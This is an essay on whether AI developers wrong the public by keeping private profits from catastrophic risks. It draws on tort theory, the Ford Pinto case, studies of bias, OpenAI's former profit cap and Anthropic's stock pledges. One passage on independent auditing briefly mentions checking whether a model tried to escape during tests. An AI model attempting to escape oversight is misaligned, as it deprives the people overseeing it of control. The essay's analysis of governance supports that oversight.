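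Reciprocity becomes harder to judge as more people use AI. Two banks whose AI agents could each disrupt the other's systems resemble two motorists, so neither should owe the other for an accident that happened despite ordinary care. Two frontier developers endanger each other much as two planes do. But less than a sixth of humanity uses ChatGPT each week, and asking it for a recipe is far less dangerous to others than training its successor. Fletcher asked whether everyone in a community has to take up crop dusting before its risks count as reciprocal, or only half of them, and whether a motorist and a cyclist impose the same kind of risk, but he had no formula for answering either question. Widespread use would weaken claims between users much more than claims against the few companies that train the largest models.

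Adam Slavny's *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* finds no convincing moral reason for Fletcher's principle and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. Both count against the ordinary developer, which chose to build the model and whose owners took most of the gains. If the developer that shares its gains is liable, the main reason must be that it could have avoided the risk, since its victims received the same share of the benefits as everyone else.

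### Making those who profit pay

Gregory Keating's *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (1997) defends a more direct link between gains and losses. Enterprise liability makes businesses pay for the accidents characteristic of their work even when they have taken reasonable care. Keating observes that scholars mostly debated whether this discourages accidents or provides cheap insurance, while judges mostly defended it as fair. He cites a study by James Henderson, who found that judges in product cases relied on fairness more than efficiency but had more trouble explaining why fairness supported their decisions.

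Keating argues that people who benefit from a risk should also bear the cost of the accidents that come with it. He includes customers as well as shareholders. In a 1982 case against the asbestos company Johns-Manville, the New Jersey Supreme Court spoke of buyers who "profit" from using a product. The principle would also apply to a charity. One of Keating's main examples involves the Coast Guard, which is not run for profit. A 1968 judgment held the United States government liable after a drunken Coast Guard sailor flooded a dry dock.

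Fletcher thought spreading losses among those who benefit was a matter of distributive justice, which concerns how much each person should have. He wanted tort law to keep to corrective justice, which concerns what one person owes another for a particular injury. Keating replied that the duty to pay does arise from what the enterprise has done. He went further in *Distributive and Corrective Justice* (2000), arguing that fairness in tort law is mainly about dividing the burdens and benefits of risky activities.

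The solvent developer satisfies Keating's principle, but the ordinary developer clearly breaks it, since its owners take 80% of the benefits and bear 5% of the expected loss. Everyone gained equally from the sharing developer, so under the principle everyone should pay equally. After the catastrophe, each person would owe the victims' families about $2,500 for a project that had brought them $18.75. The charity's gains all went to its patients, who would owe $2 million each, and hardly anyone would bill sick people for that. Most people's sense of fairness seems to take account of need, so a cure should not count as profit the way a dividend does.

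### Who decides

Insiders and outsiders differ in more than money. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people involved in a risk into those who decide, those who benefit and those who are exposed. These roles can overlap, and he looks for troubling combinations. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, apply the roles to AI developers, using a classification by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff.

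The ordinary developer decides and benefits while others bear the risk, an arrangement Wolff classes as an externality and links to moral hazard. When the sharing developer divides the gains equally, the people at risk also benefit, but someone else still chooses for them, as a paternalistic doctor might. The charity's arrangement resembles a court's or a regulator's, because the people who decide, benefit and bear the risk are three different groups. The solvent developer bears the financial loss, but outsiders still risk dying.

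Changing who gets the money therefore does not give outsiders a say. Douglas and colleagues connect this to domination, which political philosophers define as power over other people that no effective rules constrain. In their example, a company tests driverless taxis in a suburb. Its passengers chose to ride and can hold it to account. Other road users can only campaign for a ban, and they have no control over how the cars behave beyond the traffic laws. By the same reasoning, all four AI projects dominate outsiders if the developer answers to nobody.

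Known rules, a duty to explain decisions and penalties for breaking the rules can make arbitrary power accountable without giving everyone a veto, even if the owners keep all the profit. People who fear domination would therefore accept a closely regulated private developer more readily than a generous one that nobody can overrule.

### When payment is impossible

Every view that relies on compensation has difficulty with large, irreversible losses. Kaldor and Hicks asked whether the winners could compensate the losers, but after human extinction there would be no winners or losers left. Economists can try to price the risk in advance, but someone who accepts $12.50 for a 1.25-in-a-million chance of death need not accept $1 million for a 10% chance, and few people would accept any sum for certain death. Gains on later projects also cannot always offset a loss on an earlier one. Hansson points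 out that the average outcome is a reliable guide only when there are many separate decisions, and that no number of other decisions would make up for a nuclear war.

Fletcher would allow useful but dangerous activities to continue because their victims could recover damages. That reason no longer holds if nobody can pay or nobody is left to be paid. The right to equal security that he defended would then need some other protection, such as a ban or strict limits on the activity, though he did not discuss extinction.

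Keating's argument covers enterprises that can spread the cost of accidents among the people who benefit. In the example, everyone's gains together come to $150 billion, which would pay for less than 1% of the catastrophe. The gains from 200 such projects would total $30 trillion, enough to cover the one catastrophe expected among them, but only if people had saved most of the money and the catastrophe did not come early.

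A developer could instead pay for the risk beforehand. In the example this would cost $100 billion, or $12.50 per person, and would leave owners and outsiders with the same expected gains as in the case of the solvent developer. For a 1% risk of extinction, it would cost $800 trillion, more than 500 times what Anthropic was worth on December 1. The principle that those who profit should pay does not settle what a developer should do when it cannot pay. A rule that whoever cannot pay must not go ahead would be an addition to that principle, and it would stop a charity with a cure for cancer as well as a company seeking profit.

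Hansson's condition can still be used here, because it applies before anyone is hurt. A small chance of extinction might be to an outsider's advantage if AI would probably cure that person's illness, but not if it would mostly make the owners richer. The outsider can no longer count on benefiting in return from other people's risky projects later, since there would be none after an extinction. The possible benefits of this project and earlier ones would have to be enough.

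### Which views make the split a separate wrong

The table gives each view's verdict on the four versions, for a catastrophe that money could compensate.

| View | Ordinary developer | Sharing developer | Charity | Solvent developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit test | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Fletcher | Wrongs victims it cannot pay | Wrongs victims it cannot pay | Wrongs victims it cannot pay | Acceptable, because it pays |
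| Hansson's condition | Unfair unless the wider system makes up for it | Acceptable to most, though not to someone who values safety more | Unfair unless outsiders can expect similar help | Acceptable if the outsiders' share is fair |
| Keating | Unfair | Fair only if everyone shares the losses too | Fair only if the patients bear the losses | Fair |
| Domination | Wrong if unaccountable | Wrong if unaccountable | Wrong if unaccountable | Wrong if unaccountable |

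Keating and Hansson hold that the division of gains matters even when the developer takes exactly the right amount of care, and Slavny holds that it matters then for deciding who should pay. Fletcher objects to uncompensated injury, and the writers on domination object to unaccountable power. Good incentives would not remove either wrong, but private gain is not part of them. Only supporters of the cost-benefit test can treat the asymmetry between private gains and public losses purely as a sign of bad incentives, and if they also care about inequality, their position depends on a working tax system.

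The disagreement is ultimately about whether one person's gain can justify another's uncompensated loss. Anyone who thinks it can't has a complaint against the ordinary developer that better safety rules would reduce but not remove. That complaint is strongest for medium-sized disasters, where moving money from owners to victims would do some good.

When the risk is extinction, how the profits are divided hardly matters. If Anthropic's shareholders had given away the company's entire $1.4 trillion value on December 1, each person in the world would have received about $175. If a life is valued at $10 million, $175 would compensate for an extinction risk of about one in 57,000, and Dario Amodei's estimate of the risk is thousands of times higher. Nearly all the benefit that could make such a risk worthwhile to an outsider would have to come from what the technology does for them.

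## Whether private profit makes imposing the risk worse

People tend to think worse of a danger when somebody profits from it. In one of the seven studies in *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017), participants judged an imaginary organization more harmful to society when it was described as "for-profit" than when it was described as "non-profit". Many people would likewise think worse of a company that built a dangerous AI than of a university that built the same one.

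People who think private profit makes imposing the risk worse could have any of three reasons. They might think greed is a worse motive for endangering people than curiosity or patriotism. They might suspect that money distorts judgement, so that people who stand to profit honestly underestimate the danger. Or they might believe nobody has a right to keep money made by putting others at risk. Each reason calls for a different remedy. For example, a founder with better motives would resolve the objection to greed but might misjudge the danger just as badly.

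### Killing for money in the criminal law

Lawmakers often treat murder for money as especially bad. In American federal cases, a jury choosing between life and death may count killing for "anything of pecuniary value" against the defendant. In England and Wales, a judge sentencing an adult for murder normally starts from a minimum of 15 years, or from 30 if the murder was for gain, as in a contract killing. The starting point is harsher still, life with no prospect of release, if the killer meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

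Workplace accidents are a closer comparison with AI, because the employer does not want anyone to die. In a 1998 case against F Howe & Son, an engineering firm, the English Court of Appeal said that deliberately breaking safety rules for profit seriously aggravates the offence. English judges still hold it against an employer if it cut costs at the expense of safety.

In all these cases, the defendant has already committed a crime, and the money affects only the punishment. An employer who makes a fortune while following the safety rules commits no crime, but breaking them is a crime even if the aim is to finish a children's hospice on time. There is also a practical reason for harsher sentences, since someone who kills for a fee may well do it again for another client.

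### Blame and permission

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a reason for drawing the line in the same place. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he argues that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, not on which of those reasons motivated the person. If a surgeon performs a necessary operation well but cares only about the fee, the patient can't complain that the surgeon should have refused to operate. The motive is relevant to blame, which in Scanlon's account means concluding that people's attitudes have damaged their relationship with others and changing one's own attitude to them accordingly.

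Suppose two founders release identical models after identical tests, one to cure diseases and the other to get rich. The public faces the same danger and can expect the same benefits from both releases. On Scanlon's view, if one release is permissible, so is the other, though people have good reason to think less of the second founder.

Scanlon allows some exceptions. Motives help predict what people will do next, so the public might reasonably worry that the yacht buyer will skimp on testing once a rival catches up. Motives can also affect whether an act is permissible when the act's meaning depends on them. Steven Sverdlik goes further in *Motive and Rightness* (2011), arguing that a motive such as racial prejudice can make an act wrong. Matthew Hanser had argued in 2005 that what we permit or forbid is acting on particular grounds, so we cannot judge an act without considering the agent's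 reasons.

Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a position like Scanlon's with the example of a bomber pilot whose bombs will destroy a munitions factory and kill children in the hospital next door. She thought it absurd to tell him to decide whether he may drop them by asking himself which result he intends. Her opponents reply that killing children as a means of frightening the enemy is worse than killing them as a side effect.

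Even if her opponents are right, profit does not make an AI developer's conduct wrong in this way. Developers earn money by selling models and would lose money in a catastrophe. Any deaths would be a side effect, just as they would be for a developer who wanted to cure diseases. Someone could object that a greedy developer shows contempt by treating strangers' lives as worth less than money. But if that contempt led the developer to take too few precautions, the lack of precautions would be wrong whatever the motive.

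### What Ford did

The best-known story of a company trading lives for money is that of the Ford Pinto, which led to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). In May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway. A car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles an hour hit it from behind, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. The jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that sum.

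The evidence against Ford was strong. Its own tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision at about 20 miles an hour, and the results had reached the executives who approved the car. The individual repairs cost between $1.80 and $9.95, and Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour for $15.30. Harley Copp, who had run the crash tests, testified that management went ahead to save money.

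The court also relied on a 1971 report in which Ford's engineers, discussing a proposed federal safety standard, recommended waiting until 1976 to add protection costing $4 or $8 a car. The delay would save $10.9 million in 1974 and 1975. The judges concluded that Ford had been "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

The famous "Pinto memo" is a different document, which Ford employees wrote in 1973. They estimated that a rule against fuel leaks would cost $11 a vehicle on 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million, and would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued those benefits at $49.5 million, using $200,000 for a death and $67,000 for a serious burn. Those two figures came from the federal safety regulator, according to an EBSCO reference article.

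Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the story notorious. It claimed that burning Pintos had killed 500 to 900 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. The law professor Gary Schwartz re-examined the evidence in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to WardsAuto, a trade magazine, he found that the memo was about American vehicles in general, dealt with rollovers instead of rear-end collisions, and did not cover the cost of lawsuits. Ford wrote it for regulators, and it came too late to influence the design of Grimshaw's car, which Ford built in October 1971.

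Federal investigators had counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires by the late 1970s. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites Schwartz's figures of 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million Pintos each year, against 7.3 per million for small cars in general. In another analysis, limited to rear-end collisions with fire, the Pinto's death rate was about 22% higher than that of other small cars, though Schwartz warned against drawing strong conclusions from this result.

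None of this clears Ford, whose managers knew the tank was weak and sold the car anyway. The memo shows how much the result depends on the value placed on a life. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) gives $9.1 million as the figure then used in American transport policy. At that value, preventing the 180 deaths alone would have been worth more than twice the cost of the rule, even after adjusting that cost for four decades of inflation.

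Profit also played a smaller part in the legal reasoning than in the popular story. Under California law, Ford had acted with "malice" if it consciously disregarded the probability that people would be hurt, so managers who had kept the weak tank to meet a launch date would also have met that test. The judges mentioned profit when describing how badly Ford had behaved and when asking whether the penalty was large enough to deter a company worth $7.7 billion. The $3.5 million penalty was about 0.05% of that (the judgment's own percentage is about ten times too low).

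### Companies that count the cost

If weighing lives against money angers people, a company might fare better in court if it never made the comparison. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident, but the descriptions differed in whether and how the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits.

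A sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, and one summary of the study reports that analysis made them more frequent. When a company valued lives at a higher figure of the kind government agencies use, the mock jurors imposed a larger penalty, apparently because they took that figure as their starting point. Viscusi thinks this is perverse, since the usual test of negligence is whether a precaution was worth its cost.

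Real juries have sometimes reacted in a similar way. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed the cost of preventing such fires. A judge later reduced this to about $1 billion. Viscusi also cites a $250 million award against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy died when a minivan's rear door opened. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for tools and 50 cents a vehicle. Jurors could easily weigh 50 cents against a child's death while overlooking how rarely the latch failed. An appeals court later set that award aside.

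MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* replied that the result was unsurprising after the outcry over Ford's refusal to spend $11 a car, the version of the story that Schwartz had disputed. A survey is also limited in what it can show about trials, because its participants did not sit through weeks of evidence or argue with eleven other jurors. Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* criticized a book of such experiments, including Viscusi's, for "overreaching". In further experiments, Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* found that awards varied with how the economic analysis was presented. Expertise also seems to help. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than the jury-eligible participants.

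The experiment does not show that people object to profit in particular, because the defendant was a company in every version. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues (2000) described to participants a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend $1 million on saving a child or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he agonized over the choice, even when he saved the child. People seem to dislike anyone weighing a life against money.

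Punishing companies for estimating a danger may leave them knowing less about it. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* blames the hostility of courts for the poor safety culture at General Motors, which told staff not to write words like "defect" or "safety" in reports. The company failed for years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, which it eventually linked to 124 deaths. In 2007 it had put the cost of a recall at about $100 million. At $9.2 million a life, preventing those deaths would have been worth $1.1 billion. Fear of juries is a plausible explanation for the silence, but a company can have other reasons to avoid hearing about defects.

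### How a stake changes honest judgement

People with money at stake can misread evidence without lying about it. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer (1995) gave pairs of volunteers the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. In each pair, one volunteer played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. They negotiated over real money and could earn a bonus by correctly predicting what a judge would award.

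When the volunteers knew their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was about $7,000, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The volunteers had the same facts and a reason to be accurate, so the most likely explanation is that knowing their side changed how they read the file.

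Professional training does not remove the problem. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) asked 139 auditors to judge ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined working for the company that prepared the accounts were 30% more likely to approve them than those who imagined working for another firm. The auditors had no money at stake, and some of the effect may have come from loyalty to an imaginary client.

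A study of bankers suggests that people can underestimate a risk even when they stand to lose a lot themselves. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) looked at the homes bought by 400 people who worked in mortgage securities before the 2008 crash. Anyone who expected house prices to collapse could have sold early or put off buying, but the group did no better with their own homes than lawyers or stock analysts, and some did worse. Their optimism was apparently sincere, though the study cannot show that their pay caused it.

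Sincere optimism could easily lead the developer in the example to the wrong decision. Building the model carefully was worth $50 billion to society if the chance of catastrophe after precautions was 0.5%, but it would lose society $50 billion if the chance was 1%. A team that sincerely mistook a 1% risk for 0.5% would go ahead, even if it expected to pay for the whole catastrophe.

Nobody has measured this bias at a frontier developer. Dario Amodei's estimate of the danger doesn't look like wishful thinking, but someone can give a frightening estimate for the industry and still judge their own company too generously. The bias may most easily distort beliefs that a model is ready or that rivals would be more reckless, because the evidence for both is ambiguous and a company's survival can depend on them.

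### Who may keep the money

Some gains are plainly not the owner's to keep. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned. The murder would have been just as wrong if the grandfather had been penniless, but the court would have had no inheritance to take away.

Courts are more cautious when a wrong is part of a profitable routine. Open Casebook's *Torts* reproduces the case of Ira Gore, who discovered that BMW had sold him a repainted car as new. He valued his loss at $4,000 and asked for $4 million in punitive damages because BMW had sold 983 such cars. The jury awarded the $4 million, Alabama's supreme court halved it, and the United States Supreme Court threw out the remaining $2 million in 1996 as grossly excessive. The California Supreme Court considered a similar question in 2005, after a jury awarded $10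 million against Ford for concealing a used car's history of transmission repairs. It held that judges could treat a fraud as worse because it belonged to a profitable practice, but could not use one buyer's lawsuit to take away all the profit from that practice.

A person can also owe money without having done wrong. During a storm at Duluth in 1905, a crew kept its ship tied to a dock, and the waves drove the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. Minnesota's supreme court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay because the ship had been saved at the dock owner's expense. A charity that saved its ship this way would have owed the same $500.

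These cases support critics of AI companies who argue that developers should give up profits from reckless releases and compensate people hurt by justified ones. They do not support taking the remaining profit from a developer that took proper care and paid for the harm it caused. Sharing that profit more widely would need a separate argument that the original split was unfair.

### Taking the profit away

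Removing profit would not reliably make a dangerous project safer. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory had no shareholders, but Soviet officials still blamed contaminated meat for years. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, NASA engineers told him that the chance of losing a shuttle was about one in 100, while managers said one in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Pressure to protect budgets, schedules and reputations seems to have been enough to make its managers underestimate the risk, even without a profit motive.

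Most useful goods come from people who want to make money. If a company and a state laboratory made the same vaccine with the same rare side effects, it would be strange to say that the company wronged its patients more. The company may even use its profits to fund better trials.

A founder with a mission and a large shareholding is harder to classify, because one person can want both to cure diseases and to be rich. Anthropic's co-founders would each keep about $4 billion at the offering price, even after giving away what they have pledged. The pledge reduces their personal gain, but it also gives them a charitable reason to want a high share price. Scott Wiltermuth found in 2011 that people cheated more when someone else shared the proceeds, perhaps because they could tell themselves they were doing it for the other person.

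The worry about distorted judgement holds up best in these comparisons, provided it covers the influence of prestige, power and a good cause as well as money. Greed may make a reckless developer more blameworthy, but a greedy motive alone cannot make careful conduct reckless. The claim that developers should forfeit their gains depends on some other wrong or an unpaid debt.

Disclosing a developer's financial stake to the public can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose how they were paid. Disclosure may have made them feel free to exaggerate. When a developer discloses its stake, the public has reason to distrust its safety claims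 but doesn't learn how much to discount them.

An executive who gives up equity removes one source of bias but not the others. Sam Altman told US senators in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, yet he was running one of the fastest-moving companies in the industry. We can't know whether he would have moved even faster with a large stake.

Having an independent person judge the risk addresses the problem more directly, so long as the developer does not choose or pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested this on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about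 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

Nobody can remeasure a 0.5% chance of catastrophe the way inspectors could remeasure a chimney, so an outside judge of an AI model would have to check narrower claims, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the model tried to escape during them. The judge might also be biased towards caution, because the public blames officials for disasters but seldom for cures that arrive late.

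## Capping or giving away the profits

In March 2019, OpenAI limited what its investors and staff could earn. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit, but it needed billions of dollars for computers, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that outsiders could invest in. OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated a limit in advance, and any profit above the limits belonged to the nonprofit, which also controlled the subsidiary.

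OpenAI's first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, so the cap mattered only if the company became one of the most valuable in history. As TechCrunch noted, a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after it had returned $1 billion. American shares have historically returned about 10% a year, and at that rate it takes 48 years to multiply money by 100. Doing it in ten years takes a return of 58% a year. Even the cheapest Anthropic shares that Amazon and Google bought, worth about 40 times their purchase price at the offering, would be less than halfway to such a cap.

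Later investors had different limits. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap, apparently for new investors, was in "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that gathers the public evidence. Journalists reported in 2023 that the limits would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not confirmed it. At that rate, a limit rises about sixfold in a decade, and an investor who had reached it could still have earned 20% a year, twice the usual return on shares.

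OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a stake in the subsidiary. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

### What a cap does to the developer's choice

Without a cap, the hypothetical developer expects to gain $140 billion if it builds its model without care and $115 billion if it spends $30 billion on care. Suppose a cap cuts the owners' gain from $150 billion to $50 billion, and the owners must pay for care out of their own share. They still do better by skipping care, since they expect $40 billion without it and $15 billion with it. Only a cap below $10 billion would stop the careless project, but the careful one loses them money at any cap below $35 billion. The cap reduces the owners' possible gain but leaves their loss in a catastrophe limited to the company's $1,000 billion.

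The owners prefer care, however, if the company pays for it before dividing the profit, which is how a cap on payouts like OpenAI's would normally work. Care then reduces the profit from $150 billion to $120 billion. The owners still receive their $50 billion, and the nonprofit gets $70 billion instead of $100 billion. Care therefore costs the owners nothing and halves their chance of losing the company.

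| Cap on the owners' gain | Without care | With care, if owners pay for it | With care, if the company pays before the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$140bn | +$115bn | +$115bn |
| $50bn | +$40bn | +$15bn | +$45bn |
| $20bn | +$10bn | −$15bn | +$15bn |
| $8bn | −$2bn | −$27bn | +$3bn |

In the last column, any cap below $125 billion makes the owners careful, but only if they are sure the project will earn more than the cap. Investors who have made 5 times their money under a cap of 100 times still pay their share of every safety test. Many precautions also take time, and if a delay lets a rival take the market, the owners could lose the $50 billion itself.

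A cap also makes risky bets less attractive. Suppose a company can choose between a certain $50 billion and a 50% chance of $150 billion, with nothing otherwise. Without a cap, the owners prefer the gamble, which is worth $75 billion on average. If a cap limits them to $50 billion, the gamble is worth only $25 billion to them, so they take the certain sum. A cap doesn't discourage gambling when the owners have nothing left to lose. The failing developer that owed more than it owned would still rush out its untested model, because a one-in-five chance of $50 billion is better than nothing.

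Whoever receives the profit above the cap has a reason to want enormous profits. A nonprofit that controls the company could pursue them as hard as any investor if it cares mostly about its own budget, but it would choose what is best for society if it also counts the public's losses. OpenAI's cap therefore relied on the character of the nonprofit's directors.

The cap does more for fairness. If the careful developer kept $50 billion and gave the remaining $70 billion to people outside the company, those people would expect to gain $5 billion as a group instead of losing $65 billion.

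### When rivals chase a vast prize

A cap would help most where the size of the prize drives the danger. In Tan's model of two rivals, a launch costs $90 billion and has a 90% chance of being safe, and both rivals race whenever the prize exceeds $100 billion, however bad the catastrophe would be. Capping the winner's gain at $80 billion would stop them, because the expected gain would be $72 billion, less than the cost of the launch.

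The cap would have to cover both rivals. If only one accepted it, the other would still launch, and the public would face the same risk from a different company. A cap also applies only to money, and the first company to build a very powerful AI might gain influence and fame that no contract can limit.

In 2019, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if its investors received little or nothing. This addressed racing more directly than a profit cap, which only makes beating competitors less profitable, because a merger would remove a competitor.

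A company that caps its profits when its rivals don't also has more trouble raising money, since investors can get uncapped returns elsewhere. Companies are therefore most likely to loosen or drop a voluntary cap just as it would start to limit returns. If OpenAI's first investors had bought in at a $3 billion valuation and the company had issued no new shares, they would have reached their 100-fold cap at $300 billion, a valuation OpenAI passed in 2025.

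### The end of OpenAI's cap

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization, which replaced its old ownership claims with new ones. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with a stake now owns ordinary stock, with no cap on its value. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors kept the remaining 47%. The deal also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has sold new shares since, so these percentages have probably fallen.

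The Foundation gave up a claim that would have paid out only if the company was extremely successful, in return for a share of the profits at any level of success. If the old caps had entitled investors and staff to a total of $1 trillion, for example, the Foundation would have received only the profits beyond that amount.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's 26% |
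|---|---|---|
| $500bn | $0 | $130bn |
| $1,250bn | $250bn | $325bn |
| $10,000bn | $9,000bn | $2,600bn |

The Foundation does better under the new terms if the company is worth less than about $1,350 billion, and much worse if AI turns out to be as valuable as OpenAI predicted in 2019. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, defended the change in *Built to benefit everyone*. He argued that the Foundation now has a direct path to large resources before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most kinds of work). The Foundation promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's dangers.

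The last row of the table leaves out the Foundation's warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. The warrant gives the Foundation extra stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. Below that price the warrant pays nothing, and above it the payment grows with the price. Someone who held only the warrant would welcome a gamble that might send the price very high, because a failure would cost them nothing. The 26% stake gives the Foundation a reason to avoid such gambles, since it could lose the whole stake.

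The Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit and can replace them at any time. Delaware's attorney general, who represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there, reviewed the plan for a year. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists her conditions for not objecting. On safety and security, the for-profit's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not on the for-profit's board but can attend its meetings.

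The California Attorney General (2025) obtained similar promises in a signed memorandum, which a San Francisco court can enforce. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's stated mission. The state can hire experts to examine the change at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum gives the state no explicit veto.

These rules could matter more to safety than the cap did, because they apply directly to the decision to release a model. A director who obeyed them would spend the $30 billion on care in the example, whatever the effect on the share price. But when the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the for-profit's board, and they owe duties to both. One of the seven was due to leave the for-profit's board within a year.

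Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Despite the profit cap, many of them wanted to sell shares in a pending deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

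OpenAI's planned stock-market listing in 2027 would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because only the Foundation holds the special class of stock that carries the right to choose directors. The Foundation's board may decide to give up that stock. A listing would also bring in thousands of new shareholders whose gains are uncapped.

### Anthropic's gifts of stock

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns, but the company, its staff and its founders have promised to give away part of their stock. Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes.

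The company made its own gift in October 2026, when it committed 846.8 million shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The shares were about 5% of the company and worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, report that the money could go to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, or help for workers affected by AI, but not to lobbying or political campaigns. The board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50%. Canelakes estimates that the next such rise would come at about $124.50 a share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi points out that the shares carry no votes until the fund sells them, so the gift does not give the public any say in the company.

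About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged stock to charity. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before September 30, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Employees also receive special votes on some company matters, almost in proportion to the shares they have pledged.

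The seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stock is worth about $112 billion at the offering price. In its prospectus, Anthropic called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares make up about a tenth of the company, so Anthropic's figure of 20% apparently includes the founders' stock. If so, nearly half of the promised total depends on pledges that the founders can revoke.

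The founders could give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing and still control ordinary shareholder votes together. They jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on those matters. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that founders keep their part in that vote as long as they hold 2% of that stock.

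### Gifts that grow with the share price

Giving away a fixed percentage reduces the giver's gains and losses by the same proportion. If the owners of the hypothetical developer gave away 80% of their stock, they would expect to gain $28 billion without taking care and $23 billion with it, so they would still choose not to take care. A 5% gift would change these amounts even less. A cap can change the choice because it removes only the highest gains, but an 80% pledge leaves founders with a fifth of every dollar their stock gains, however rich they already are.

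A founder could instead promise to keep, say, $100 million and give away everything else. Any rise in the share price would then go to charity, and the founder would not profit personally from rushing a release. The promise would have to be binding, because a founder who could withdraw it would still have a personal reason to want a higher price.

Even a binding promise to give away profits would leave a founder who cares about the charities with a reason to want a higher share price. Company matching strengthens that incentive. If an employee pledges $1 million of stock and the company adds $3 million more, a 10% rise in the share price brings the employee's chosen cause an extra $400,000, compared with the $100,000 the employee would have gained by keeping the stock. For someone who cares as much about the cause as about their own bank account, matching quadruples the reward for a higher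 share price.

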